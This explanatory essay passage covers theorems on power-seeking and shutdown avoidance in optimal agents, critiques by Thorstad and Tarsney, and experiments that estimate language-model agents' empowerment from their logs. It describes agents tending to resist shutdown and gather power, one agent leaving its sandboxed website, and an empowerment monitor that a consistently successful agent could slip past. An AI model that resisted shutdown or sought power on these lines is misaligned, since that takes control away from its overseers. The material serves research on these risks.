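Two of Turner and colleagues' results give conditions for this kind of agreement. Proposition 6.9 compares two actions in the same state, one of which leads to a copy of everything the other leads to. For example, a hall could have one door to the open house and another to the restricted house. The open house offers copies of both of the restricted house's options and one more. The proposition also requires that no third action leads to any of the same places. A back door straight into the open house's garden would break this condition, since agents that wanted the garden might use it instead.

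If both conditions hold, the action with more options is at least as likely to be optimal for most distributions of rewards, whatever the discount factor. "Most" here means a majority in the vote over rearranged rewards. Under a similar condition, that action also tends to lead to more POWER.

The proposition doesn't cover the library and the corridor. An agent can settle in the library on its first step, but it has to move on from the corridor, so the corridor doesn't offer a copy of that option. Theorem 6.13 covers this case for agents that care only about their long-run average reward, so it compares only the patterns they can end up in, such as staying in one place or going round a loop. If one set of patterns contains a copy of another, and no state in either set appears in any of the agent's other worthwhile long-run patterns, agents tend to end up in the larger set.

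A state that an agent can never leave allows only one long-run pattern, so most reward functions usually favour avoiding it. Turner and colleagues illustrate this with a textbook grid of 11 squares, where the agent can stay on any square but one is a trap it can never leave. If the squares' rewards are independent and identically distributed, each square is equally likely to have the highest reward, so a far-sighted agent avoids the trap for 10/11 of reward functions. If the trap stands for being switched off, most reward functions favour staying on, even if that takes a complicated series of steps.

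Their other example is the video game Pac-Man, with its usual scoring replaced by any reward function. If a ghost catches Pac-Man, the game stops on a final screen that never changes. If Pac-Man escapes, many other outcomes remain possible. Far-sighted agents therefore tend to avoid the ghost, although a reward function that favours that final screen would make them run into it.

An optimal Pac-Man player doesn't seek power outside the game, because its environment contains only the game. Turner and colleagues suggest that optimal policies in a model of the real world would tend to seek power over the real world. Their theorems don't prove this, since nobody has written down such a model and checked whether it meets the theorems' conditions.

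### Going to trade school first

Turner and colleagues also prove that an action can lead to more POWER but be optimal for fewer goals. *Clarifying Power-Seeking and Instrumental Convergence* explains this with an example from Rohin Shah, one of Turner's co-authors. A school leaver can go to college, which leads to either of two careers, or to trade school, which leads to a third career but still allows them to go to college afterwards.

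Suppose that only the careers carry rewards, which are independent and uniform, and that the student looks far ahead. All three careers are open from trade school, so its POWER is 3/4. Only two are open from college, so its POWER is 2/3. But trade school is the best first step only if the best career is the one not open from college, which happens a third of the time. For the other two thirds of goals, the student should go straight to college, because trade school would be a detour. Turner and colleagues' proof has the same figures.

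Trade school does better on average because its gains are larger than its losses. When the third career is the best, it is worth 3/4 on average, while the better of the other two is worth 1/2. Trade school therefore gains 1/4 for a third of goals, which accounts for the whole difference of 1/12 in POWER. For the remaining goals it only adds a delay, which hardly matters to a student who looks far ahead. Optimality probability does not depend on the size of these gains and losses.

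POWER is a better guide for a student who doesn't yet know which career is best but will find out after the first step. That student should go to trade school if the delay does little harm. A student who already knows which career is best has no reason to accept a delay for options they won't use.

The example depends on the careers being the only source of reward. If trade school had an independent reward, some students would go there first just because they enjoyed it, and each choice would be optimal half the time. If the trade school course were longer, college would again be optimal more often.

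*Clarifying Power-Seeking and Instrumental Convergence* corrected Turner's interpretation of an earlier theorem after Shah and Vanessa Kosoy pointed out a problem with it. The college example rules out any general result that optimal agents head for the states with the most power. Some powerful states are too far out of the way, so what most agents do depends on where they start. Agents also gather power in order to use it, so a policy may gain POWER at one step and give it up at the next. Turner and colleagues compare this to a consumer who earns money to spend it.

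A comment on the essay suggests another reason to take a detour. An agent may have a poor map of its environment, or the environment may change. If a few paths turn out to be closed, a place with routes to almost everywhere will probably still have them, while a direct route to one goal may fail completely. The theorems don't account for this advantage because they assume the agent knows its environment perfectly.

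### Is empowerment what goals converge on?

Jacob Cannell, an AI researcher, makes the stronger claim that different goals converge on empowerment, at least for agents that plan far ahead. If he is right, we could predict a capable agent's behaviour by calculating its empowerment, without knowing its goal.

The school leaver is a simple test of this view. Over two steps, a student at trade school can reach any of three careers, for an empowerment of 1.58 bits, while a student at college can reach two, for 1 bit. A student who sought only empowerment would therefore go to trade school. They would then go to college rather than start a career, because a career leaves no further choices and so has an empowerment of zero. But trade school followed by college is not the best path for any goal, since a student can start the third career straight from trade school and can reach the other two by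 going directly to college.

A weaker version of Cannell's view, in which an agent first collects options and then pursues its goal, is more plausible here. A student at trade school who wants one of the other careers would go on to college and start that career one step late. With a discount factor of 0.95, this delay reduces the career's value by 5%. In environments where detours are short and most goals are far away, the early behaviour of many agents could look a lot like a search for empowerment.

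The hall with four doors and seven switches is a harder case. Empowerment is higher when the switches work, but every agent that wants to enter a room needs the doors, and the switches don't help it do that however patient it is. Goals can converge only on options that help achieve some of them, but empowerment also counts options that don't help achieve any.

### Two agents with unrelated goals

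The theorems concern a single agent, but the worry about AI is that a system might gain power at people's expense. Whether one agent's gain is another's loss depends on how their goals are related and how they respond to each other.

Suppose two flatmates are choosing between two films, and each flatmate's reward for each film is drawn independently and uniformly between 0 and 1. Whoever holds the remote control picks the film they prefer and averages 2/3, while the other averages 1/2. Each would do better with the remote, even though their tastes aren't opposed. If their tastes were identical, both would average 2/3 whoever held it.

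Simulations on small grids have produced a similar pattern when measuring POWER for a simulated human and a simulated AI that share an environment. The human learned first and then stopped adapting. The AI then learned how best to act around the human, which made it the dominant party. When the two had unrelated goals, positions that gave one more POWER tended to give the other less, so they became rivals over useful positions even though their goals weren't opposed.

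Simulations with one agent suggest why two far-sighted agents could want the same few places. In a maze, a short-sighted agent has the most POWER at junctions, which are scattered throughout it, while a far-sighted agent has the most near the centre. The differences may be tiny in absolute terms, however, because a far-sighted agent loses almost no POWER by taking a step it can easily undo. The simulated worlds were also very simple, so the results show that such rivalry can arise, but not how common or severe it would be among real systems.

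One agent can gain power without taking it from another. In *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, the philosopher Christian Tarsney describes friends ordering a pizza together. They all like mushrooms and green peppers, but they are so deferential that any of them could get any other topping just by suggesting it. Each therefore has complete power over the pizza. Tarsney expects power to become at least partly rivalrous once people want different things and won't defer to each other, but he leaves the exact conditions open.

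### From useful to catastrophic

Thorstad accepts that power is useful for many goals, but argues that the case for AI catastrophe needs much more than this. Bostrom infers that agents will probably pursue what would help them achieve their goals. But agents usually care about more than one thing, so they may not pursue something that would help with one of their goals. Money would help Thorstad with many goals, but Thorstad wouldn't rob a bank even with no chance of getting caught, because Thorstad also cares about other people's welfare and the rule of law.

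Even if agents pursue power, they may not pursue much of it. Most people want to earn money, but few would rob a bank for it, and hardly anyone seeks permanent control over humanity. An argument for catastrophe has to show that many AI systems would seek that kind of control. Thorstad finds no such argument in the theorems. They concern an agent's ability to achieve its own goals, which could include saving whales or benefiting humanity.

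Turner and colleagues mainly apply their results to shutdown, and they only conjecture that optimal agents would also gather resources at the expense of others. Thorstad points out that resisting shutdown matters most if a system is already trying to do something terrible. Such resistance would explain why people couldn't stop the system, but not why it was trying to do something terrible in the first place. Getting rid of people may not help an agent keep its options open either. Thorstad cites the philosopher Dmitri Gallow, who argues that disempowering humans could remove options, since it would leave an agent with fewer others to interact with.

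Thorstad also uses the counting argument to reach the opposite conclusion. Suppose designers replace the single shutdown state with "Dreamland", a large network of harmless states, such as counting different numbers of sheep, that an agent can never leave. On the grid with a trap, a far-sighted agent entered the trap for one reward function in 11. If 100 Dreamland states replaced the trap, each with its own independent reward, the agent would enter Dreamland for 100 reward functions in 110, or 91%.

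If the theorems predict real behaviour, it seems designers could make AI systems safe by giving them a Dreamland with many states in which to count sheep. A defender could reply that a sensible agent would see these states as much the same and value them alike. Thorstad has some sympathy with this reply, but it undermines the original argument, which relied on counting shutdown as one state and everything else as many. If the number of states in Dreamland doesn't matter, it is unclear why the number of states outside the trap should. The café with two tables raised the same problem for POWER.

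Thorstad's deepest objection is that rearranging an agent's rewards tells us about the agent only if it could easily have ended up with the rearranged rewards. Suppose that an agent values shutdown at 3 and everything else at 2 or less. It will shut itself down because it acts on the values it has, even though most rearrangements of them would make it avoid shutdown. Similarly, Thorstad values helping an old lady across the road at 1 and robbing her at −100. Swapping the two numbers gives a set of values that favors robbery, but it isn't by luck that Thorstad lacks those values. Adding blackmail and murder to the list of options would greatly increase the number of rearrangements that favor crime without making Thorstad any more likely to commit one.

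This objection is strong against treating the proportion of rearrangements as a probability, but weaker as reassurance about AI. The analogy works because a normal upbringing makes most people unwilling to rob old ladies, and it is disputed whether training does something equally reliable for AI systems. As evidence that it might, Thorstad asked OpenAI's GPT-4o to imagine that it was a superintelligent computer with the sole aim of curing cancer quickly, and it refused to give everyone tumours to speed up the research. But a sensible answer about an imaginary case is only weak evidence of how a system would act given the opportunity.

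Turner and colleagues anticipated part of this objection, and suspect that power also helps with the goals people give to machines. An agent that gets a reward whenever it cleans a room, makes coffee or develops a vaccine can't get any more once someone has switched it off. These examples don't rely on random goals, but they concern agents that care only about their reward. Thorstad argues with the bank example that an agent with other values may decline a useful opportunity.

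### Goals that disagree about power

Tarsney is more sympathetic to the thesis and asks how much of it holds under very few assumptions. Tarsney models an agent's goal as a utility function over final outcomes, drawn at random from a distribution. The distribution must treat all outcomes alike, rule out no utility function, and practically never make the agent indifferent to everything, but it can otherwise be anything.

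If one position offers every lottery that another offers and at least one more, an agent with random goals is more likely than not to choose it. If the larger set extends beyond the smaller one in every direction, the agent will almost certainly choose the position with the larger set, and will accept some risk of a bad outcome to reach it. Tarsney argues that this supports some of Bostrom's examples. A dead agent has only one lottery left, and a living agent could usually get the same lottery by doing nothing. An agent given free information could always ignore it.

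Real choices are rarely this simple, because most actions close off some possibilities while opening others. Tarsney proves that no complete ranking of positions can predict the choices of all random agents. The proof uses two positions that different kinds of goals rank in opposite ways. With four possible outcomes, the positions are as follows.

- In the "veto" position, the agent rules out one outcome, and chance picks one of the other three with equal probability.
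- In the "boost" position, the agent raises the probability of one outcome to 1/2, and the other three have a probability of 1/6 each.

An agent that is easy to please might give a utility of 1 to three outcomes and 0 to the fourth. It prefers the veto, which guarantees a utility of 1, while the boost gives it 5/6. An agent that is hard to please might give a utility of 1 to a single outcome and 0 to the rest. It prefers the boost, which gives it 1/2, while the veto gives it 1/3. Which option most agents choose therefore depends on whether most are easy or hard to please. We can't determine that just from knowing that the distribution treats outcomes alike.

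Choosing a distribution over utilities doesn't always determine which position an agent is more likely to prefer. With independent uniform utilities, average attainable utility is exactly 0.6 in both positions, and an agent is equally likely to prefer either one. Other distributions would break the tie, but the prediction would then come from an assumption about the agent's goals.

Agents' choices are easier to predict when they can gain absolute power, meaning the ability to bring about any outcome with certainty. No agent could do better than this, whether it is easy or hard to please. Tarsney shows that the ability to bring about nearly any outcome with near certainty is almost as attractive.

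An agent may still decide not to seek absolute power. Suppose an agent values its best outcome at 1 and its worst at 0, and a failed bid for absolute power would lead to the worst. If it expects 0.5 without seeking power, it should try when its chance of success is above 50%, but if it expects 0.9, it should try only when the chance is above 90%. The thesis is therefore most informative about agents that are very capable and dissatisfied with their prospects. Tarsney expects it to be much less informative about agents in a world like today's, where nobody can realistically hope for absolute power and seeking more power is often risky.

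Tarsney also considers agents that object to seeking power in itself. If such an aversion is possible, no position is certain to attract every agent. But someone who knows nothing about an agent's values has no more reason to expect it to dislike power than to like it, so the weaker claims about what is likely may still hold. Tarsney does not argue that the goals of real AI systems will be anything like random, but says that even a 50% chance that the first superintelligent agent would seek power would be "more than enough to worry about".

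### Agents that are not optimal

The original theorems apply to optimal policies, which real systems almost never follow. Turner and Prasad Tadepalli later replaced optimality with a much weaker condition, retargetability, in work that forms a chapter of the 2022 dissertation. A decision-making procedure is retargetable if changing one of its inputs, such as a reward function, can redirect it from one set of outcomes to another.

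For example, suppose Pac-Man can end up with the ghost, a cherry or an apple, and that these have utilities of 3, 2 and 1 in some order. An agent that picks the outcome with the highest utility chooses the ghost in two of the six possible orders and a fruit in the other four. The same is true of an agent that picks the outcome with the lowest utility. An agent that makes mistakes, but is more likely to pick outcomes with higher utility, also ends up with a fruit more often than with the ghost when we average over the six orders. All three agents end up with a fruit more often because swapping the utilities changes where they tend to go, and there are more fruits than ghosts. An agent that always turns left isn't retargetable, because changing its utilities doesn't affect what it does.

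Turner also gives a minimum strength for the tendency, and this minimum rises with the amount of power at stake. If ten other outcomes are as easy to aim for as the ghost, at least ten times as many settings favour those outcomes as favour the ghost. Turner argues that useful methods of training AI are often retargetable, because developers want to use the same method for many tasks.

This addresses the objection that real agents aren't optimal, but not Thorstad's objection about rearrangements. A training method that could produce many different agents may still reliably produce one kind when developers use it as intended.

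Victoria Krakovna and János Kramár dealt with training more directly in 2023. They assume that a trained agent learns some goal that fits the rewards it received in training, and then consider a new situation where it can either shut down or carry on. The training rewards rule out many goals but don't determine the value of states that never came up. If carrying on leads to four new states and shutdown leads to one, and all five are equally likely to be the best, the agent has only a one-in-five chance of shutting down. Under their assumptions, an agent that behaved well throughout training would still be likely to avoid shutdown.

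The goals in this result are no longer completely random, which is an improvement, but the argument still treats the values of unfamiliar states as interchangeable. Thorstad expects a capable system to carry over what it has learned, just as a person who has learned not to rob old ladies doesn't need a separate lesson about old men. Experiments could investigate how far a system generalizes in this way, but the theorem assumes an answer in advance.

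Turner has since become more cautious about applying the early results to trained systems. Those results treat a reward function as a description of what an agent wants, which Turner now calls a misconception that can seriously distort people's understanding of AI. In training, a reward changes a system's internal workings by strengthening whatever led to the reward. The resulting system may not value reward at all, just as a dog trained with biscuits may come to enjoy fetching sticks. So even if we know which policy would earn the most reward, we can't conclude that a trained system has learned it.

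## Tests on language-model agents

Anyone with a record of a system's behaviour can measure how much its actions influence what happens next, even though its training rewards don't reveal what goals it has learned. Song and colleagues estimated the effective empowerment of language-model agents from logs of their runs, then compared it with how well each agent did at its assigned goals. They expected the two to rise together, partly because of the theorem that links effective empowerment to average reward.

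In the abstract of the ICML 2026 version of their paper, Song and colleagues say that empowerment "strongly correlates with average task performance", but this holds in only some of their tests. The models they tested, such as GPT-4o, o3 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, have since been replaced by newer ones, so the results are evidence about the measure, not about what agents can do now.

### Picking the real future out of 256

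In a small game, one can calculate effective empowerment by counting how often each action in each state leads to each later state. This doesn't work for web pages, whose text rarely repeats exactly. Song and colleagues' method, EELMA (Estimating Empowerment of Language Model Agents), instead trains a neural network on a guessing task.

1. Take one step from a log: the text the agent saw, the action it took, and a state from later in the same run. Nearer states are more likely to be picked than distant ones.
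2. Turn each text into a short list of numbers, using an existing language model and a small extra network.
3. Collect 256 of these steps. For each one, score all 256 later states by how well they fit the agent's situation, and train the network to give the real one the highest score.
4. Train it to do this both with and without knowing the agent's action.
5. Subtract the score without the action from the score with it, and average the differences over the log.

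After ideal training, each score is the logarithm of how much more likely the later state is than it would be for a random step in the log. Subtracting one from the other leaves

$$\log\frac{P(s_+ \mid s,a)}{P(s_+)} - \log\frac{P(s_+ \mid s)}{P(s_+)} = \log\frac{P(s_+ \mid s,a)}{P(s_+ \mid s)}$$

and the average of this quantity is effective empowerment.

For example, suppose a log covers 100 rooms, each with two exits leading to places that no other room leads to, and the agent chooses between the exits by tossing a coin. A random step from the log ends in any particular place with a probability of 1/200. Knowing the room raises the probability of the real destination to 1/2, which is 100 times as high, for a score of 6.64 bits. Knowing the action as well raises it to 1, for a score of 7.64 bits. The difference is 1 bit, the correct value for an even choice between two exits.

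### Where the estimate can go wrong

Adding the same amount to all 256 scores for a situation doesn't change how they compare, so the guessing task can't determine that amount. If the amount differs between the scores with and without the action, the difference biases the estimate. Song and colleagues acknowledge that some bias of this kind remains. *Measuring Empowerment from Offline Data for Intrinsically Motivated Exploration* (Garg, Myers and colleagues, 2026) uses a training task that avoids the problem in theory. Its network separately classifies each pairing of a situation and a later state as real or not, which gives both sets of scores the same offset, so the offset cancels.

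Large environments cause another difficulty because they give the network little practice at learning what actions do. In the example with 100 rooms, the action helps with a guess only if the other 255 later states include the other place the same room leads to, which happens about 72% of the time. With 1,000 rooms, this happens 12% of the time, so the room alone is usually enough to identify the right answer.

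Even a perfect estimate of effective empowerment can include correlation as well as influence. If an agent hums a different tune for each goal, and the recorded state doesn't include the goal, the humming counts towards effective empowerment even if it affects nothing. Researchers could exclude such cases by setting the agent's actions themselves, but they can't do that with a log of past behaviour.

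### Grids and disks

Song and colleagues first tested the estimator in two text games that were small enough for direct counting. In one, GPT-4o-mini moved around a five-by-five grid with boxes on it. In the other, Claude 3.5 Sonnet played the Tower of Hanoi, a puzzle about moving disks between three rods without ever putting a larger disk on a smaller one. Under that rule, four disks can be arranged in 81 ways.

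The estimates ranked states in much the same order as direct counting did, with rank correlations of 0.80 to 0.94. As one would expect, estimated empowerment was higher when agents could move the boxes, and when the disks were spread out instead of stacked on one rod. Illegal moves, which changed nothing, scored much lower than legal ones.

Rewording the states barely changed the average estimate in the grid but sharply lowered it in the Tower of Hanoi. A small language model rewrote each state in varied language, for instance describing disks 4, 3, 2 and 1 as "quadruple", "third", "pair" and "first". In the grid, the estimate went from 0.149 to 0.155 bits, compared with 0.134 from direct counting on the original text. In the Tower of Hanoi, it fell from 0.223 to 0.025 bits, although the true figure was about 0.295. Some of the rewrites may have lost information about the disks, but real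 text can be unclear too.

Removing the instruction to reason step by step before acting reduced effective empowerment from 0.19 to 0.01 bits in the grid and from 0.29 to 0.09 bits in the Tower of Hanoi, and it also reduced rewards. Letting the agent remember its last three steps raised empowerment in the Tower of Hanoi from about 0.3 to 0.4 bits. Larger Qwen2.5 models had more empowerment than smaller ones, but Gemma and Llama models showed no such pattern.

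Harder versions of the games also lowered empowerment and reward. With more boxes or more disks, the agents fell further short of the maximum empowerment, which Song and colleagues calculated with the Blahut–Arimoto algorithm. Across all these variations, agents with more effective empowerment generally earned more reward.

### Four websites

The more realistic test used WebArena, a set of working copies of websites where agents carry out tasks such as finding the price range of a printer. Song and colleagues used four of its sites: the code-hosting service GitLab, the forum Reddit, an online shop, and the shop's administration pages. They measured performance by discounted reward, which gives more credit for finishing a task in fewer steps.

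They report correlations of 0.83 to 0.94 between empowerment and discounted reward on three of the sites, and no clear relationship on the shopping site. Their published figures for three OpenAI models give the same range. The table shows each model's success rate and effective empowerment, followed by the correlations across the three models.

| Site | GPT-4o-mini | GPT-4o | o3 | Correlation with discounted reward | Correlation with success rate |
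|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GitLab | 11%, 0.42 bits | 14%, 0.51 bits | 12%, 0.38 bits | 0.94 | 0.84 |
| Reddit | 5%, 0.42 bits | 14%, 0.71 bits | 17%, 0.39 bits | 0.86 | 0.19 |
| Shop administration | 9%, 0.36 bits | 15%, 0.46 bits | 17%, 0.36 bits | 0.83 | 0.29 |
| Shopping | 16%, 0.50 bits | 13%, 0.69 bits | 15%, 0.55 bits | −0.11 | −0.99 |

A correlation across three points is weak evidence, because three random points would give a correlation of 0.83 or more about one time in five. The high correlations mostly reflect GPT-4o coming first in both empowerment and discounted reward on those three sites.

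The choice of discounted reward also matters because it lowers the score of slower agents. On Reddit, o3 completed more tasks than GPT-4o but had a lower discounted reward, because it took about 20 steps per success compared with GPT-4o's 14. Effective empowerment also gives more weight to the near future, which may be why it was higher for the faster model. Effective empowerment was a poor guide to which model completed the most tasks. o3 had slightly less of it than GPT-4o-mini on Reddit, although o3 succeeded more than three times as often.

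Song and colleagues suggest that reasoning about prices was the bottleneck on the shopping site. An agent might find every page about a printer and still misread the price range. In WebArena, an agent finishes by stating its answer, which leaves the website in the same state whether it is right or wrong. A measure of influence over later pages therefore can't detect whether the answer was correct.

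Pooling all four sites and adding a fourth model, Qwen2.5-32B, lowered the rank correlation between empowerment and discounted reward to 0.39, partly because empowerment depends on the site as well as the agent. The three OpenAI models averaged 0.51 bits of empowerment on Reddit and 0.39 bits on the shop's administration pages, but they earned less reward on Reddit.

Another problem was specific to Qwen2.5-32B, which left the copy of the site in 43 of its 106 Reddit runs, most often for the real Reddit and sometimes for Reddit's help pages or a blank page. Its actions still affected which page it saw next, so they counted as influence, but they didn't help with tasks that it could complete only on the copy.

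The calculation doesn't use the agents' goals, but the experiment still relied on giving agents varied tasks. Effective empowerment is low for any agent that always does the same thing, so Song and colleagues had language models write extra tasks to make the behaviour in the logs more varied.

### An airline, a shop and many kinds of error

Song and colleagues also used τ-bench, a test in which an agent uses software tools to help a simulated customer, for instance by changing a booking. They compared three sizes of Qwen2.5 on tasks for an airline and a shop. In the airline tasks, models with more empowerment earned more reward.

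The models had little success in the shop tasks. The smaller models made many different invalid requests, which produced many different error messages. Since the request determined the message, the estimator counted this variety as control over the future, the same failure as with the board of switches in the hall.

One remedy would be to count only changes to the shop's records and ignore the wording of messages, much as Ji and colleagues counted only what their Crafter agent was carrying. But the only purpose of some tasks is to send the customer a message.

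### Comparing empowerment with simple variety

If agents do well because they explore widely, a simple measure of how varied their behaviour is might predict reward as well as empowerment does. Song and colleagues compared empowerment with five such measures. The table gives each measure's rank correlation with discounted reward, where each data point is one model on one website or one type of customer service.

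| Measure | WebArena (16 points) | τ-bench (6 points) |
|---|---|---|
| Effective empowerment | 0.39 | 0.71 |
| Entropy of states visited | 0.16 | −0.71 |
| Entropy of actions | 0.09 | −0.54 |
| Share of states covered | −0.04 | −0.20 |
| Length of run | −0.12 | −0.54 |
| Share of visited states that were new | −0.38 | 0.60 |

Empowerment did best in both tests, but there isn't much data. A measure unrelated to reward would have about a one in 15 chance of reaching a correlation of 0.39 with 16 independent points, and the same chance of reaching 0.71 with six. In τ-bench, empowerment's lead over the share of new states is so small that swapping two neighbouring ranks could remove it.

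There is still good reason to expect empowerment to do better than measures of variety. *Intrinsic Motivation in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) explains that empowerment is the variety of outcomes minus whatever remains unpredictable once we know the action. Measures of variety leave out this subtraction. If a website shows a random article whatever the agent clicks, the agent sees a lot of variety but has zero empowerment. The subtraction doesn't help with the shop's error messages, because they were both varied and predictable from the agent's requests.

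Simple measures of variety, such as entropy, can be informative in other settings. *Intrinsically-Motivated Humans and Agents in Open-World Exploration* (2025) studied adults, children and AI agents playing Crafter. People who made more progress tended to have higher entropy and empowerment. Entropy rose quickly and then levelled off, while empowerment kept rising steadily, so empowerment may be more useful for telling experienced players apart.

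### What happens when an agent logs in

The project grew out of a concern about power-seeking. *Scaling Empowerment Estimation of a Language Model Agent*, an early description by MATS, the research programme where the work began, says there was no practical way to measure power in language-model agents. Song and colleagues therefore tested whether their estimate of empowerment would rise when an agent gained access to more of a website.

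The researchers changed the shop's administration site so that agents had to find the username and password on another page and log in. GPT-4o-mini never managed this. GPT-4o did in 137 of 182 runs when it could remember its previous step, but in none of 20 runs without that memory.

Average empowerment was 0.365 bits when the agent typed a valid username or password and −0.127 bits when it typed an invalid one. The difference was clear for passwords (0.210 bits against −0.152), but for usernames it could have been due to chance, partly because the agent typed only 22 invalid ones. No reward depended on logging in, so the estimate identified an important moment without anyone labelling it.

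True empowerment can't be negative, so the figures for invalid attempts must be off by at least 0.127 and 0.152 bits. These errors are large compared with the values for valid attempts. The ranking of actions may still be useful, but the exact numbers are unreliable.

Under this definition, if an agent typed the right password every time it reached the login page, the true value would be zero, as it was for the visitor who always takes exit 3. A monitor that relied on this measure could miss that agent but flag one that only sometimes gets in. Comparing the agent with a less capable one, or with its own behaviour before it learned the password, might avoid this problem.

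### The same idea in robots

Nobody seems to have repeated these tests with newer language models, but Garg and colleagues adapted the estimator to simulated robots in October 2026. They applied it to recordings of a four-legged robot moving through a maze and playing with a ball. The estimates showed the broad pattern of where the robot had more influence, but they were noisy.

Garg and colleagues' own method estimates the most influence the robot could have, rather than the influence shown in the recordings. It uses only the recorded data to learn 50 skills that lead to futures as different from each other as possible. The estimates were highest at the maze's two main junctions and close to the ball, and dropped when the robot kicked the ball out of reach. The researchers had to judge maps of these estimates by eye, because nobody can calculate the true values in such an environment.

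Another test checked whether the estimates helped robots learn to reach goals. In five of nine combinations of task and recorded data, a robot learned faster or did better with a bonus for passing through places with high empowerment. In the other four, it did about as well as without the bonus. The bonus depended on the highest empowerment along the robot's route, because a bonus at every step could have kept the robot in high-empowerment places instead of letting it move on to its goal.
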